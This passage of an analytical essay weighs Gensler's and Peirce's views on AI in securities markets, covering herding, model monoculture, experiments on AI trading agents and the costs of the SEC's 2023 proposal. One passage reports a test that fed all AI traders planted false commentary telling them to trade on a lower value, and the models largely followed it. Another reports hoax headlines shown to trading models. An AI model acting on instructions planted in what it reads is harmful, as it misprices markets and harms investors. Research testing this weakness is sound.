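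Peirce had suggested guidance or a roundtable as alternatives in her dissent, and she developed the idea in later speeches. On April 8, 2024, she said the SEC might do better to treat AI much as it had treated the internet in the previous century, answering firms' questions as they arose instead of adopting one sweeping rule. She quoted this passage in her June 6 remarks, *Protecting and Respecting Investors*, and urged the agency to "take a breath", help firms meet their existing obligations, and be open to exempting them from rules where appropriate. She pointed out that regulators do not restrict the telephone when swindlers use it to sell worthless shares.

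The history partly supports her. The SEC issued guidance on electronic media in 1995, 1996 and 2000, and cited it in the 2023 release as precedent for its approach. But that guidance mostly concerned matters such as how to deliver documents electronically, so it is less useful for dealing with software that learns which message will make a particular customer trade.

The phrase "artificial fears" comes from Peirce's remarks at the March 2025 roundtable, which the SEC published as *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence*. She said the Commission had fallen victim to sensationalism with its 2023 proposal and should not get lost in artificial fears. She preferred to study particular problems, which she thought less daunting than designing a grand solution to "imprecise AI fears". She also accepted that AI could pose risks to investors or markets and that the Commission might have a role in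 dealing with them. The roundtable was an idea she shared with Crenshaw, who claimed credit for suggesting it.

Peirce's view changed little in her last year. According to the law firm Katten's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry*, she told a 2026 seminar for compliance and legal staff at securities firms that earlier rulemaking had taken a "suspicious view of using new technology". She also said that firms remain responsible for what their AI agents do, and that AI could help the SEC conduct more comprehensive examinations.

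Peirce did not answer Gensler's herding argument in her dissent or in her speeches of June 2024, March 2025 and May 2026. The omission from the dissent is understandable, because the proposal was about conflicts of interest. The SEC did suggest in the release that technology with a wide reach could cause herding among investors. But removing conflicts would not have removed that danger, because investors could still all receive advice to sell on the same day from a model that does not factor in the firm's revenue.

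The closest reply is a general case for restraint. In *Dad Jokes*, a speech to financial economists on May 8, Peirce (2026) argued that market participants usually know the relevant facts better than regulators do and bear the consequences of their own bad decisions. This argument works well for a firm deciding whether a model suits its business, but less well for herding, because a firm may know its own model thoroughly without knowing how many competitors rely on the same one, and other firms bear part of the cost if they all sell together.

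## What the evidence says about their disagreements

Gensler's and Peirce's best-known statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Gensler forecast a crisis in which many firms rely on the same models, while the rule Peirce attacked was about firms using software against their own customers. Gensler did not mention herding or financial crises in the statement the SEC published on the day of the vote, and neither did Peirce in her dissent.

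The release discusses herding in only one paragraph of its economic analysis, and that paragraph does not mention shared base models. In it, the SEC cited the staff report on GameStop and argued that firms have too little reason to prevent herding because other people bear part of the cost. The SEC hoped that removing conflicts of interest would make investors trust the technology more, so that a loss of confidence in one firm's software would be less likely to spread to others, but it did not claim that this would stop the herding.

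Software that creates a conflict of interest can even reduce herding. In one of the SEC's examples, software automatically messages clients only after they have withdrawn a certain amount of the money on which the firm earns fees. The firm has a conflict, but the SEC accepted that the message could help clients if its main purpose was to stop them overreacting to a brief fall in the market. By discouraging clients from selling, such a message would also slow a sell-off.

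### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Economists define herding more narrowly than Gensler did, as traders ignoring their own information and copying others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested AI models for this kind of herding, using an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run on 32 financial professionals and published in 2009.

In the experiment, an asset starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A simulated market maker then adjusts the price. In the basic version, the price reflects whatever the earlier trades reveal, so traders do best by following their own signals. In the other version, the market maker isn't told whether there has been any news and adjusts the price too slowly,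 so traders can do better by following the crowd.

Hansen and Lee averaged the results from four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The figures below come from the fuller tables that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented at a Bank of Finland conference in June.

| | Followed own signal | Herded |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, basic version | 45.7% | 4.9% |
| AI, basic version | 61.0% | 0% |
| Professionals, slow price | 50.9% | 6.2% |
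| AI, slow price | 97.4% | 0% |
| AI, slow price, with guidance on maximising profit | 18.7% | 47.4% |

The models avoided herding partly by reasoning poorly, so the first four rows count less against Gensler than they seem to. In one round, most of the earlier traders had bought and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its own signal, valuing the asset at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. The correct values, which take the earlier trades into account, were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. With guidance on this point, the models herded in almost half of their decisions, and their average expected profit per decision rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A trading firm would have good reason to give its models the same guidance. This kind of herding can move prices towards the asset's true value faster, although Hansen and Lee warn that it can also make them overshoot.

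The experiment also did not test Gensler's main fear, that everyone would receive the same signal, because it gave each trader a separate one. Traders that follow their signals 97% of the time are reassuring only if those signals differ, since with identical signals nearly all of them would make the same trade. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that they did not study monoculture. They also did not study collusion, but they cite simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading algorithms learned to coordinate and earned more than they would have under competition.

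Bubble experiments have given mixed results. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put AI models in a laboratory market where human traders tend to produce bubbles. The models kept prices close to the asset's true value, but their strategies varied less than people's. By contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports human-like biases that together produce familiar market patterns, and *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form.

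Nagaraj and Lee point out that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents follow the crowd more when markets are under stress. A useful test would repeat the herding game with a sudden fall in price and give some groups of traders signals from one shared model.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If competing models make different mistakes, having more suppliers reduces the risk Gensler describes. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and fair value, then measured how closely the remainders moved together.

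If *N* models have remainders with variance *σ*² and average correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*². Adding models shrinks only the first term. Ross and colleagues put *σ*² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Going from one model to three would cut the variance from 0.021 to about 0.014, but no number of models would bring it below 0.010.

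They also found that more capable models behaved more alike, while having the same maker made no significant difference. That would weaken the case that competition between suppliers will prevent herding, but the evidence on makers is thin. The models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a maker, and they could easily have missed a real difference.

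*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) has more encouraging evidence for diversity. It tested models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google on hoaxes that had once moved real markets. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet, with one name changed | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
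| False Pentagon report | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually kept its shares after the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes and replied that the news needed confirming. If each model advised a third of the market, about two-thirds of the market would sell after the tweet and all of it would sell after the press release. When prices fell without any headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price was down 6% and its position was losing money.

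Similar behaviour is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which an asset's fair value jumps from 100 to 120 and later drops to 90. As AI models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed fair value more closely. The researchers then showed every AI trader the same false commentary claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

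This test is harsh because the commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures how readily they obey planted text. The market also had no well-informed people who could profit by buying when the AI traders sold too cheaply. Even so, the experiment supports Gensler's concern about shared data, which he raised alongside shared models. Firms that use different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same false report.

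The best remedy may therefore have little to do with who makes the model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates AI agents that advise retail investors, with falling prices feeding back into each agent's risk check. Making the automated rules less synchronized reduced market-wide selling, but spreading the clients across more AI providers did not. This is partly because every agent in the simulation uses the same market data and risk models. The result still suggests that regulators should ask what makes firms sell, as well as which model they use.

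### How many models does finance depend on?

Gensler expected the US to end up with two or three base models. The experiments above used models from six developers: Anthropic, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some, such as Meta's Llama, are open-weight, so a firm can download and run its own copy. That protects the firm if the supplier has an outage or changes the model, but every unmodified copy has the same flaws.

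Having six AI suppliers to choose from doesn't show how many the financial industry relies on. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), Danielsson and Uthemann expect a few large vendors to dominate because training is expensive and skilled staff, computing power and financial data are scarce. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) makes a similar argument and compares dependence on a few AI vendors to dependence on clearing houses, which nobody can replace quickly.

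International bodies share some of Gensler's concerns. According to Hansen and Lee, the International Monetary Fund listed herding among the most cited risks of generative AI in capital markets in 2024. They also cite the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, on monoculture and the Bank of England on market concentration. But in November 2024 the Board complained of a "scarcity of consistent, representative data on AI usage", as quoted in Money and Banking. The SEC similarly wrote in 2023 that it lacked specific information on how much firms relied on outside technology providers.

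Regulators could largely settle the question of concentration by asking firms which models and data they use for which decisions, and publishing the market shares. Waiting for a crisis would be a poor test. Danielsson and Uthemann report that a typical country in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich, has a systemic crisis about one year in 43. If the risk were the same every year, such a country would have about a 21% chance of at least one crisis in a decade. Gensler's "nearly unavoidable" implies a much higher probability, so AI would have to add most of the risk. Even if a crisis came when he predicted, investigators would have to show that firms had made the same trades because they shared a model or data source.

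A regulator who shares Gensler's concern already has tools other than a conflict-of-interest rule. Money and Banking suggests checking whether the circuit breakers that pause trading could contain AI-driven herding, making emergency lending automatic, and requiring firms to hold more capital and liquid assets if AI makes markets more volatile. These measures would help whether people or software caused the herding.

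### Do prompts cost investors money?

Gensler's argument about trading apps depends on the assumptions that prompts make people trade more, that the extra trades cost them money, and that firms tune the prompts for revenue. The SEC's best evidence in the release on the cost of trading was research by Barber and Odean showing that frequent traders earn lower net returns than infrequent ones. The SEC attributed this to overconfidence. But overconfident people may trade too much without any prompting, so the research doesn't show how much a notification costs the person who receives it.

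The SEC cited less evidence on the effect of the prompts themselves. It cited a 2022 report on game-like features by Ontario's securities regulator and research likening some trading apps to gambling, but gave no effect sizes. It also cited early design research identifying features that could make investors more thoughtful, so the effect of a prompt depends on its design.

In the 2004 Federal Trade Commission experiment on disclosure, customers who learned what mortgage brokers earned became biased against brokers' loans, even when those loans were cheaper. This undercuts Peirce's confidence that people use disclosure well, but it also shows that they don't ignore it, which was one of the SEC's worries about lengthy notices. The result may not carry over to trading apps, because people take longer to choose between mortgages than to tap on an alert.

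A broker could answer most of these questions by extending the A/B test described earlier, in which one group's notifications favour revenue and the other's do not. It would show half of each group a notice about the conflict and compare the four groups' returns after costs a year later. If annual returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across customers, the broker would need about 25,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point. An app with millions of users could easily run a test of that size.

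If favouring revenue made no difference to returns, Gensler's case against that app would be weak. If it lowered returns but the notice closed the gap, disclosure would be enough, as Peirce argued. If the gap remained, there would be a good case for making the broker eliminate or neutralize the conflict. The 2023 proposal would have made firms run tests of some kind, but the SEC said it would generally keep what firms gave its examiners confidential, so the public might never have seen the results.

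### Would the rule have cost more than it saved?

The SEC estimated that, after the initial work, firms would have spent about $231 million a year on finding and dealing with conflicts. Paperwork, which it estimated at $43,417 per firm, would have added about $780 million, for a total of just over $1 billion a year. The SEC also reported that 41.3 million US households had a brokerage account or an individual retirement account. On these rough figures, the rule would have covered its running costs if it had saved these households an average of about $24 a year each.

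That is a small amount, and avoiding one options trade could save a customer more. But many of these households rarely trade, so most of the savings would have had to come from the minority that trade actively. The calculation also uses the SEC's estimates as given, although Peirce had good reasons to doubt them, and it leaves out the tools that firms might have abandoned.

The SEC gave examples of what investors might lose. A firm might decide that a chatbot giving investment advice was too costly to test and use people instead, even if the chatbot was more efficient. Brokers that mainly serve institutions might cut back on ordinary customers. The SEC also expected benefits, with investors trusting the technology more and firms competing harder on fees. It did not quantify any of these predictions.

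The rule might also have increased the concentration that Gensler feared. A small adviser that could not afford to test its own software would have had a reason to buy software a vendor had already tested. If a few vendors had won most of this business, more firms would have used the same software. This is speculative, but the SEC did not consider it in its discussion of herding.

Peirce's claim that existing law was enough is strongest for investment advisers. They must already deal with any conflict that they cannot fully disclose, which would include conflicts hidden in opaque software. FINRA also already requires a broker that offers an investment analysis tool to explain the tool's method and limitations and to disclose whether it favours certain securities. That requirement weakens the case for applying the 2023 proposal to Uyeda's example of a retirement calculator.

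Gensler's case is strongest for brokers' prompts that are not recommendations. An app might send a truthful alert about a fast-moving stock to the customers most likely to overtrade. The alert may not be misleading enough to count as fraud, and FINRA's requirement that communications be fair and balanced mainly covers what a message contains, not why the software sent it to a particular customer.

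Peirce's view has in effect been the policy since the SEC withdrew the proposal, and enforcement can test that view. A successful case against a broker over a truthful prompt that was not a recommendation would support her claim that the SEC already had the power it needed. If examiners found prompts that clearly cost customers money but that the SEC had no legal basis to act against, that would support Gensler.
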